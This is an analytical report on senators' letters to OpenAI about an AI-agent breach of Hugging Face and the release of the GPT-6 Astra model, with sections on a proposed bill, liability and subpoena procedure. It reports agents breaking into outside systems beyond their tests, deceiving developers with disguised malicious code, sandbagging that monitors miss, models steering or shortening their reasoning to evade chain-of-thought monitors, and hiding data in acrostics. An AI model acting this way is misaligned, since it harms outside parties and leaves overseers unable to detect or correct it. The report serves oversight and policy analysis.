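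The evidence better supports his claim that the agents worried about being caught, though they mostly worried about the grader, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. METR searched the transcripts for attempts to deceive people and found relatively few, but says it could have missed worse cases. In the clearest examples, agents tried to deceive Hugging Face, for instance by labelling a malicious code change as temporary diagnostics. METR also found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

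Blumenthal wrote that the operation had broken into "other firms". The plural is defensible because Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted its agents had accessed four accounts on four services. Of the activity OpenAI had identified, only the Hugging Face breach compromised a whole platform.

He also wrote that this could be considered a federal crime, but did not name a law. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access computers without authorisation, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the breach.

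A bigger problem is that Blumenthal treated the breach, the German wiki and the other websites as parts of one "rogue operation". OpenAI says the wiki was unrelated to the breach, and the researchers who found the later sites also attributed them to a separate swarm of agents. The evidence supports a different and arguably more serious criticism, that OpenAI had a recurring problem if groups of agents with different tasks and levels of internet access independently started using message boards. OpenAI suspects a common cause, because it had trained its models to collaborate in some settings and believes the habit spread to others.

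Blumenthal wrote that agents "may have attempted" to impersonate the wiki's administrators. Ars Technica reported only that the agents' posts shared possible ways to impersonate moderators, which is evidence that they considered it.

Three of the six footnotes in Blumenthal's letter cite social media or a discussion forum. For the additional websites, he cited a Hacker News thread, which was weak evidence because anyone can post there. But Axios supported the claim the next day, reporting that researchers had added ten previously undisclosed websites to their report.

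His two footnotes on Astra link to posts on X. One supports his statement that OpenAI had disclosed the model was "less monitorable", for which a document from OpenAI would have been better evidence. He also strengthened his claim between the body of the letter, where he wrote that Astra "showed signs" of concealing its thinking when it knew it was being monitored, and his fifth question, where he wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged the model was "more prone to attempting to evade monitoring".

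The other post comes from the account of Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Blumenthal cited it for warnings by safety researchers, "including those OpenAI relied on" for its investigation. OpenAI did rely on Redwood, but Shlegeris was not one of the three people who carried out the audit.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Blumenthal's proposed remedy was the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill that he and Hawley had introduced on 29 September 2025. He told Altman that the breach showed the need for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing and oversight such as would be required" by the bill. The bill does make oversight mandatory, but its provisions on independent auditing are much weaker than he suggested.

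The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI systems, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The department would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The Hugging Face breach would clearly fall into this category, which includes scheming, meaning that a system deceives the people in charge of it, and loss of control, which covers a system that "operates beyond the scope intended".

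Testers would try to defeat a system's safeguards, as a skilled attacker would, and give the developer a formal report on the risks they found. The department would also advise Congress on whether AI might escape human control or threaten humanity's existence, and propose responses that could include nationalisation. The department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

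Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed. This could include a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), as well as details of how the developer trained it. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), says that developers would have to submit product information before deployment, but the text would require them to provide these materials only when the department asked.

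These powers would have fixed some of the weaknesses of the METR and Redwood audit. Federal officials would decide what to examine, and OpenAI could not lawfully withhold evidence from them. But the bill requires independent third-party assessments only "to the extent feasible". Those assessments would be classified, so the public might learn less from them than it did from METR.

The bill would also leave several of Blumenthal's own complaints unresolved. It defines an adverse AI incident but does not require developers to report one, so OpenAI could still have kept quiet about the German wiki unless officials asked. It also does not let the department block a model for performing badly in testing. If OpenAI had joined the programme and supplied what officials requested, it could still have released Astra on 3 September.

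Supporters see the bill as a serious start. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued that if AI can surpass human intelligence, as its developers believe, Congress needs to get serious about federal oversight. Opponents say such rules would slow American companies down. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and make it harder to compete with China.

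A government store of the most advanced models' weights would be an attractive target for spies, and the bill has no rules for protecting it. The computing threshold is also a crude measure of danger, because it would not cover a developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by law.

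The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

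## Van Hollen's letter: whether GPT-6 Astra can be monitored, and federal access to it

Blumenthal asked about GPT-6 Astra in two of his seven questions, while Chris Van Hollen made the model his main subject. Van Hollen's strongest demand was that OpenAI stop offering its models to the public if it could not show that they could be monitored well enough to be safe. OpenAI's test results justify his worry about monitoring Astra. They also make it doubtful that people would have been safer with GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model that took part in the Hugging Face breach.

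According to Jiemian News, which gives the most detailed account of the letter, Van Hollen asked OpenAI to explain publicly what risk standard it had used to approve Astra and whether it had evaluated the model with US government agencies. He also asked whether similar incidents had followed the breach and the German website posts, and questioned whether OpenAI's tests were valid. He noted that OpenAI called Astra one of its safest models, although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor and tests showed it could carry out cyberattacks. In his 10 September press release, distributed by Targeted News Service, he called on Altman to reconcile "concerning statements" about the company's ongoing development.

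### How monitoring works

A model's actions alone can be ambiguous. If it answers a question wrongly, it may be unable to answer correctly, or it may be failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An overseer can tell the difference if the model's chain of thought includes a plan to fail. Nobody can read the reasoning of thousands of agents, so developers have a second model, called the monitor, read it and flag anything suspicious.

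Monitorability is how reliably the monitor can work out what the model it watches did and why. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with Astra, describes how the company measures this. Testers give Astra tasks where they already know the truth, such as whether a hint they planted changed its answer. The monitor, which runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, then judges what happened. In some tests the monitor sees only the chain of thought, in others only the actions and final output, and in others everything.

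The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can judge Astra from its chain of thought, compared with earlier models. Most of the decrease comes from Astra's chains of thought being shorter, with more of them leaving out evidence the monitor needs and some of them empty. When OpenAI compared Astra with earlier models on longer chains of thought of equal length, most of the gap disappeared.

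The gap did not close everywhere. In one set of health questions, the testers planted information that changed Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra justified those answers on grounds that looked independent of that information. A monitor that saw everything also did worse with Astra than with Sol at most of the lengths tested.

A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra was clumsier. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures. The monitor caught Astra more often because Astra used conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol hid the figures in things like picture captions and acrostics.

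The table compares the two models on some of the tests most relevant to Van Hollen's questions. The figures are OpenAI's, except the one for mathematics, which comes from the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about what to write in its chain of thought (750 to 1,250 tokens, or word fragments) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Length of competition maths problem it can solve half the time with no written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
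| Deliberate wrong answers that a chain-of-thought monitor catches when the model has orders to hide them | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |
| Attacks an off-limits service planted in a hacking test | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a barrier during office work | 64% | 19% |
| Follows improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Reasons about being in a test during simulated coding work | 2.8% | 9.6% |

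The first three rows support Van Hollen. A monitor can rely on a chain of thought only if the model cannot easily control what it writes there. OpenAI asked its models a trivia question and told them to think about something other than the question. Astra filled its reasoning with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly. Sol discussed the strange instruction and then reasoned about the question.

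The mathematics result matters because a model that can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning can also do more complicated things without leaving a record for a monitor to check. The institute warned that its estimate may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training.

OpenAI got most of its worst results by telling Astra to evade the monitor. Those results measure what the model can do, but are little evidence of what it does without that instruction. One experiment came closer to showing spontaneous evasion. OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor reading its chain of thought caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message saying that such a monitor was watching, without asking Astra to hide anything. Astra wrote much less, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks came with no written reasoning.

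OpenAI told Astra to solve difficult maths problems secretly while it worked on software, choosing ones it could not solve without written reasoning. A monitor that saw everything noticed every time, and it also caught every attack in the planted-target experiment. OpenAI concludes that Astra cannot hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger is probably limited to misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning.

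Sandbagging remains a problem. OpenAI tested the first layer of its production monitoring system on deliberate wrong answers to a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and that layer caught almost none from either model. The company admits that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. This is serious because developers use tests like these to decide which protections a model needs.

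### Why OpenAI released Astra anyway

OpenAI responds that Astra behaves better than Sol and is harder to misuse. The company regards the model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer, and has extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools.

There is evidence for this. In the test with the off-limits service, OpenAI gave the models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, the kind that led to the breach. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the service more than half the time, while Astra never did. Astra was also harder to hijack. Gray Swan, a security company, hid malicious instructions in material that the models read, and estimated that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% of the time against Sol.

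OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. The difference is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought. A model that writes down less of what it is doing could receive fewer flags without behaving better. The test with the off-limits service doesn't have this problem because it counts attacks.

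Flags for one kind of misbehaviour, searching for credentials, became more frequent with Astra. Exposed credentials are what let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face.

Astra also reasons more often about being in a test, which might lead it to behave better than usual. To check this, OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed signs of recognising a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This is some reassurance, but the check can only detect awareness that a model writes down, and Astra writes down less.

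OpenAI calls preserving the monitorability of chains of thought a core goal of its research and says it is looking for ways to reverse the trend toward shorter reasoning. It does not know why Astra has so much control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it did not train the model directly on what its reasoning looked like, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. The claim about architecture partly answers Blumenthal's question about "opaque recurrence", but it covers only Astra's control over its reasoning, not why that reasoning is shorter.

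Van Hollen's doubts about the tests were also reasonable. On 9 September, the day before he wrote, OpenAI revised the card to stress that finding no failures in its tests does not show that Astra will behave reliably elsewhere. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about their graders, saying it wanted to reduce confusion.

### What outside researchers made of it

Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported the day after Astra's release that AI safety experts wanted to know how the model could do so much while writing out less of its reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) said models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Two outside organisations that tested Astra before its release found evidence of both, and OpenAI published summaries of their findings in the system card.

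Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task, whereas Sol had done so in 36%. But Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test in about 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Apollo had only three days with Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them.

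The AI Security Institute found no sabotage when Astra helped with simulated AI safety research. The institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, although the model wrote in a compressed style and used more phrases with unclear meanings. The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra could actually do so and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

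Its most worrying result came from a simulation of circumstances much like those of the breach. Astra faced a difficult hacking test, had already failed, and seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, it went after targets outside the test. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

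So Astra's perfect score with the off-limits service did not carry over to a different hacking test. The institute's result is not conclusive either, because Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated and may have attacked only for that reason. But the institute pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before going out of bounds. The institute was running further tests.

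### The "Critical" cybersecurity rating

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on such targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

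OpenAI tested this on real software in a laboratory. Experts supervised but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

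Irregular, the firm that evaluates models for OpenAI, had somewhat less dramatic results than OpenAI's experts. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both sets of results can be right because OpenAI's experts and Irregular used different targets.

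Despite the rating, the standard version of Astra refuses advanced hacking tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. The article also says that OpenAI initially limited access for advanced security work to a group of testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model in phases, starting with businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities.

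These restrictions mostly address misuse by people. Van Hollen was also concerned about what the model might do on its own, and poor monitoring is more dangerous for a model with this rating. In another OpenAI test, Astra found and exploited flaws in 10 of 22 programs inspired by software in the company's internal systems, including tools that restrict what a model can access, while Sol did so in only one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on this software alone.

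### What federal agencies could already see

The law did not require US agencies to assess Astra, so Van Hollen asked whether they had. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, identifies the order as Executive Order 14409 and describes it as a framework for reviewing models before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the government can get access to top models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

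The government had already gone further. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and was approving access customer by customer. The administration could therefore influence a release without a law, at least when the company cooperated.

The standard it applied is much less clear. In August, Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators had asked the administration how it decides that a model is risky enough to restrict (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Van Hollen asked OpenAI nearly the same question.

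OpenAI had already partly answered. It had applied its Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were good enough. Both relied on an internal Safeguards Report. Only a summary is public, and OpenAI says the full version contains details that could help attackers.

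Outsiders cannot easily learn what federal testers thought of Astra, or whether they tested it at all. In early November, The Information reported that the administration would not release information about the testing arrangement (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Van Hollen's question was sensible, but the administration was at least as well placed as OpenAI to answer it.

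He also wanted OpenAI to give technical information to three agencies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards within the Commerce Department; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure. The Associated Press reported that he wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have immediate access to such information so they could assess the risks of OpenAI's models.

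This would have extended existing work at the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported in June that the department was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. Altman wanted Congress to give that programme more money and more scientists, but opposed requiring government approval before a release. He could probably have accepted much of Van Hollen's request for information without changing his position.

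Van Hollen's request would have added the most by covering a model already in use, because a review that ends at release misses what the model does afterwards and any newly discovered ways to evade its monitors. Neither news report says exactly what information he wanted, but the Safeguards Report would be an obvious place to start.

The agencies would also need Astra's raw chain of thought. Ordinary users get only summaries of it. The AI Security Institute had intended to use these summaries for monitoring, but found that up to 80% of them were missing in its long simulated hacking runs. A federal tester without access to the raw chain of thought would have the same problem.

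Sharing so much has some risks. Every additional copy of sensitive material about a model's weaknesses gives spies another target. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might have its own uses for a model as good at hacking as Astra. These risks seem to be a reason to control what the agencies do with the information rather than withhold it from them.

### Should OpenAI have stopped offering Astra?

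Van Hollen's demand depends on how monitorable Astra must be, and the reports of his letter give no figure. If Astra had to be at least as monitorable as the previous model, it would fail on OpenAI's own numbers. That rule would be simple but odd, because it would penalise a company for having made a very monitorable model in the past.

A more lenient standard would require a monitor with access to everything to catch the most destructive actions. Astra would have a good chance of passing. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage a copy of the company's systems, a specialised monitor with that access missed almost nothing. OpenAI's production monitoring system did worse, because Astra sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alert, which pages the security team.

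The strictest standard would require monitors to catch a model that tries to hide any kind of misbehaviour. Astra fails this standard because of sandbagging, and Sol fails it too. Under this standard, OpenAI would have to withdraw both, and probably no developer of similarly capable models could prove that its own would pass.

Someone would also have to judge the evidence, but Van Hollen, as reported, put the burden of proof on OpenAI without saying who that would be. NIST would be the natural choice to design a test, but it cannot order a company to withdraw a product. The Commerce Department did compel Anthropic to act in June, but it used export controls, which are a very imprecise way to enforce a monitoring standard.

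That leaves OpenAI to judge itself. The company has promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It did not say what the limit was, but planned to explain more in the following months. Van Hollen's demand would have been stronger if he had asked OpenAI to publish the limit and let an outsider check it.

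The best argument for withdrawing Astra is that OpenAI's confidence in its behaviour rests partly on evidence that is weaker if the model is hard to monitor. Good test results are less reassuring if a model can recognise tests, control what it writes and fail on purpose without detection. OpenAI expects that further declines in monitorability would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many forms of misbehaviour. Pausing a model is also much easier early on, before businesses depend on it.

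On the other hand, many customers would go back to Sol, which is easier to monitor but did much worse in nearly every test of whether it respects limits, and had taken part in a real attack. Security teams would also lose a tool for finding flaws before criminals do. The evidence that Astra evades monitors comes mainly from experiments in which OpenAI told it to misbehave.

A withdrawal would also not have covered OpenAI's own tests, during which an internal model did most of the hacking. Even if OpenAI had taken every public model offline in September, it could still have run Astra and its successors internally. Van Hollen's other demand, federal access to information about those models, was the better one because it would have done more to address the problem than a ban on selling them.

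OpenAI did show later that month that it would hold a model back, when it scrapped the release of a newer Astra model. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The stated reason was the model's behavior, not whether anyone could monitor it, and OpenAI had set the bar itself.

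## Hawley's investigation: what it demanded and what powers stood behind it

Blumenthal and Van Hollen could only ask OpenAI for answers. Josh Hawley's letter of 9 September was also a request, but as chair of a subcommittee he could issue a subpoena if one Democrat agreed. Punishing OpenAI for defying a subpoena would have been much harder, because it would have required a vote of the whole Senate.

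### What Hawley asked for

Hawley wrote that he was opening the investigation "in light of new, disturbing evidence". According to Axios, he was responding to the findings in OpenAI's own report.

Reporters described Hawley's 16 questions by subject but did not list them. Axios says they concerned the breach and OpenAI's response. Kapko adds that Hawley wanted to know why OpenAI's leaders made the decisions they did. Hawley also wanted details of "other incidents of AI models going rogue", though it is not clear whether he meant only OpenAI's models. Reuters noted that Anthropic and Meta had reported breaches by their own agents, but Altman could have said little about those.

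Hawley's document requests covered detailed internal communications and exhaustive technical information about the breach, records of how OpenAI handled rogue AI activity, and the company's policies and procedures more broadly.

The internal communications would probably be the most valuable. OpenAI's report gives the company's conclusions about who knew what, while messages from June and July would show whether anyone objected when the tests continued. Companies are usually reluctant to hand over such messages, partly because people suing them could use anything that became public.

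Senator Josh Hawley had made a similar request in his 2025 letters to OpenAI and other companies about chatbots. He gave the companies about a month to reply, said his subcommittee expected their "full cooperation", and offered to discuss confidentiality agreements for proprietary material. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already turned down a chance to testify.

### Whether OpenAI was reckless

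Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour. Stanciuc points out that the evidence for this charge comes from OpenAI's own report.

Reckless people know about a serious risk and go ahead anyway, while careless people fail to notice it or think it through. In its defence, OpenAI says the staff who saw an agent using the message board in late May did not understand the implications, which amounts to saying that the company was careless.

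That defence is reasonably good for May but weaker for 27 June, when OpenAI's responders recognised the board and let the test continue. The restart on 7 July is less clear-cut because OpenAI had tried to fix the problem first.

None of this proves that OpenAI's leaders were reckless, because the company says the important warnings did not reach them. Hawley's request for internal communications was a good way to find out whether they did. Stanciuc suggests asking why the evaluations restarted, who authorised the restart, and whom staff told about what they saw in late May. If nobody senior heard about any of it, OpenAI had a serious management failure. If a senior person read the 27 June finding and let the tests continue, Hawley's word "reckless" is fair.

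Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report. Some redactions are easy to justify, because details of how the agents broke into Hugging Face could help others break into similar companies. But readers cannot tell whether a given redaction protects the public or OpenAI. The auditors had vouched for the redactions in their own report, but not for those in OpenAI's.

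A Senate committee is a sensible place to check, because it can look at material that the public cannot see. The *Rules of Procedure of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025), which also apply to Hawley's subcommittee, allow closed hearings to protect some trade secrets. A senator who discloses the committee's confidential business risks expulsion from the Senate. OpenAI might still worry about leaks, with some reason.

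Hawley's third criticism was that the outside auditors "had limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath". This is accurate because the audit's agreed scope excluded most of both.

Blumenthal had asked what OpenAI withheld from the auditors, while Hawley asked for many of the underlying records, which his staff could then examine themselves. Reviewing them would take a lot of work, since even the auditors had needed AI agents to get through the transcripts.

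### Who pays when an agent goes rogue

Hawley asked what might happen if AI agents hacked into critical infrastructure, banks or utilities, and then asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?"

Altman could not settle that question, which is for courts and legislatures, but it showed OpenAI what Hawley had in mind. At a subcommittee hearing on 30 September, which he said Altman had declined to attend, Hawley gave his own answer: "if you break it, you pay for it". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he was planning a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents. His call for new AI regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

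Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that victims or governments might be able to use existing state laws on negligence and defective products, as well as federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

In a negligence case, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. The alarms of 27 June and 5 July would be strong evidence. Criminal law is a worse fit because, as Ohm noted, criminal statutes traditionally require proof of what a human intended.

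Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a victim has to prove that the agents caused the damage but not that the developer was careless. He suggested it for cases of physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, a limit that Hawley's slogan does not include. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI would probably not have been strictly liable under Ohm's version unless a court counted a platform for AI models as critical infrastructure.

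Strict liability would give developers a strong reason to contain their agents. It would also spare victims from proving what went wrong inside a company that holds all the evidence. The main argument against it is that developers might run fewer of the risky tests that reveal what their models can do. That seems a real drawback, but developers could reduce it by testing in better sandboxes.

A lawsuit is now testing part of the existing law. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money.

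### The three letters compared

The entries for Hawley and Van Hollen in this table cover what news reports and the senators' own statements describe.

| Subject | Blumenthal | Hawley | Van Hollen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past incidents | A list of every escape and of every website or channel the agents used; when OpenAI learned of the other sites | Details of other cases of AI models "going rogue" | Whether similar incidents followed the breach and the German wiki posts |
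| Decision to keep testing | No question | Called it "reckless"; asked for leaders' reasoning | None reported |
| Outside audit | What OpenAI withheld, and whether the auditors had full access to the logs | Criticised the auditors' limited view of events before and after the attack | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | How OpenAI assessed changes that could affect oversight; why it released the model | None reported | What risk standard OpenAI used; whether the model can be monitored |
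| Federal access | No question, but promoted a bill with mandatory testing | None reported | Technical information for NIST, the NSA and CISA |
| Liability | No question, but wrote that the hacking could be a federal crime | Who is liable when AI goes rogue | None reported |
| Internal documents | Safety recommendations that OpenAI rejected or did not carry out | Internal communications, technical information, policies and procedures | None reported |

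Only Hawley challenged the decision to keep testing and requested a large set of internal records, while only the Democrats questioned the release of Astra.

Hawley was the only one of the three in a position to seek a subpoena, but he does not seem to have asked about Astra, the model that most worried the Democrats. Astra was therefore outside the only inquiry with legal power behind it, unless Hawley's broad request for policies and procedures covered the model.

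### What OpenAI owed each senator

In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held that each house of Congress can compel people to provide information it needs to make laws. Rule XXVI of the Senate's Standing Rules authorises standing committees and their subcommittees to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and investigate matters within the committee's jurisdiction. A senator who writes alone has no legal power to compel an answer.

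OpenAI could therefore lawfully ignore Blumenthal and Van Hollen, and could ignore Hawley until he obtained a subpoena. It could also reply but leave out what mattered most, as it did when it answered Casar without releasing its logs.

If OpenAI answered, however, it faced more legal risk with Hawley than with the Democrats. Section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully lie to the federal government about something material, or to conceal a material fact by a trick or scheme. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

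In matters before Congress, section 1001 applies only to certain administrative matters and to an investigation or review under the authority of a "committee, subcommittee, commission or office of the Congress". It clearly covers an investigation that follows the Senate's rules and has a subcommittee's authority, but it probably does not cover a reply to Blumenthal or Van Hollen. A prosecutor could argue that a senator's staff is an "office of the Congress", but the phrase more naturally describes a body like the Congressional Budget Office.

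Section 1505 of the same title makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct an inquiry by either house or one of its committees. Under a related definition, "corruptly" means with an improper purpose, and can include making misleading statements and hiding or destroying documents. The maximum prison sentence is again normally five years.

Hawley opened his investigation with a letter and no recorded vote. In *United States v. Mitchell* (1989), a federal appeals court held that section 1505 can protect a congressional investigation before a committee has formally authorised it. An OpenAI employee who deleted messages to keep them from Hawley could therefore have faced prosecution even without a subpoena, though openly declining to send them would not have been a crime.

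Section 1505 would probably not cover someone who deleted messages to keep them from Blumenthal. That person could still have got into trouble, because 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve evidence, according to Stanciuc.

Once Hawley opened an investigation, it was dangerous for OpenAI to lie to him, though it could still safely stay silent. This should make OpenAI's answers more reliable, but it may also make them shorter, since a cautious lawyer will cut any sentence that could turn out to be wrong.

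### How Hawley could get a subpoena

Each committee in Congress has its own rules for subpoenas. Most House committees let their chairs issue them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*. Hawley had slightly less freedom. Under the *Rules of Procedure for the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management*, which the Congressional Record (2025) printed after the subcommittee adopted them, he would have had to take these steps:

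1. Hawley tells the ranking member, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, that he wants to issue a subpoena. If Kim approves, or does not object within two working days, Hawley can go ahead.
2. If Kim objects, the subcommittee can still authorise the subpoena by a vote.
3. Hawley notifies the two leaders of the full committee, its chair, Rand Paul, and its ranking member, Gary Peters, and waits two more working days. They can waive the wait, and Hawley can skip it by certifying in writing that the subpoena is urgent.
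4. Hawley, or another member he chooses, signs the subpoena.

Paul and Peters receive notice but cannot veto a subpoena. If Kim, a Democrat, agreed, Hawley could subpoena OpenAI even if every other Republican on the subcommittee opposed it. This matters because Hawley's views on AI were unpopular with much of his party. A subpoena approved by Kim would also have been more bipartisan than the separate letters of September.

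If Kim objected, Hawley could probably win a vote. The Census Project's *Revisions to Census Oversight Committees in the 119th Congress* (2025) lists four Republicans and three Democrats on the subcommittee, so he would win if members voted along party lines.

The Democrats' one good way to resist would be for all three to stay away from meetings. The subcommittee cannot do routine business unless a third of its members are present, including at least one from the minority, so Hawley could not hold a vote there. He could poll the members individually instead, but the parent committee's rules allow any member to insist on a meeting.

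It seems very unlikely that the Democrats did this to protect OpenAI. One of the three, Blumenthal, wanted much of the same information. At the hearing on 30 September, Kim worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents had occurred because companies might never report them.

Hawley could also have asked Paul, who chairs the full committee, to issue a subpoena. According to Jenner & Block's *Congress' Subpoena and Oversight Changes Merit Businesses' Review*, the chair has been able to issue subpoenas alone since the start of the current Congress. Paul has to notify Peters and normally wait 72 hours, not counting weekends, before issuing one.

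But Paul has used this power sparingly. His first subpoena as chairman, in June 2026, went to Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute. Paul told Semafor that Fauci had been "slow-walking information to us for six months or more". If Paul waited as long with OpenAI, Hawley would have done better to use his own subcommittee.

### If OpenAI had ignored all three letters

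If OpenAI had answered none of the letters, Van Hollen's reported deadline of 17 September would have passed first. He could have written again, criticised the company in public, or asked NIST and the other agencies what they already knew about Astra. He does not sit on the Homeland Security committee, so he would have had no vote on a subpoena there. As the senior Democrat on the appropriations subcommittee that funds NIST, he could have pushed for more money to test models like Astra, but that would not have made OpenAI cooperate.

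Blumenthal's deadline was a week later, on 24 September. His seat on Hawley's subcommittee gave him more options. He was also the ranking member of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which belongs to the same parent committee. Neither position let him issue a subpoena on his own, but he could have asked Hawley to add his seven questions to one.

Blumenthal would also have been entitled to call his own witnesses on at least one day of the subcommittee's hearings if one of the other two Democrats on Hawley's subcommittee had joined him. A former OpenAI employee willing to talk would have been an obvious choice.

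Hawley's deadline was Thursday 1 October. If he had notified Kim the next day and heard nothing back, he could have notified Paul and Peters on Tuesday 6 October and issued a subpoena on about Thursday 8 October. With Kim's approval and a waiver from Paul and Peters, he could have issued it within a day. The subcommittee's rule covers witnesses and documents "at a hearing", so he would probably have scheduled one and ordered OpenAI to bring the records.

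OpenAI could not easily have asked a judge to cancel the subpoena. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *The Power to Investigate* explains that courts almost never review congressional subpoenas before someone tries to enforce them. OpenAI would have had to comply, negotiate or refuse. Companies usually negotiate, and committees often accept some of the documents, delivered in stages.

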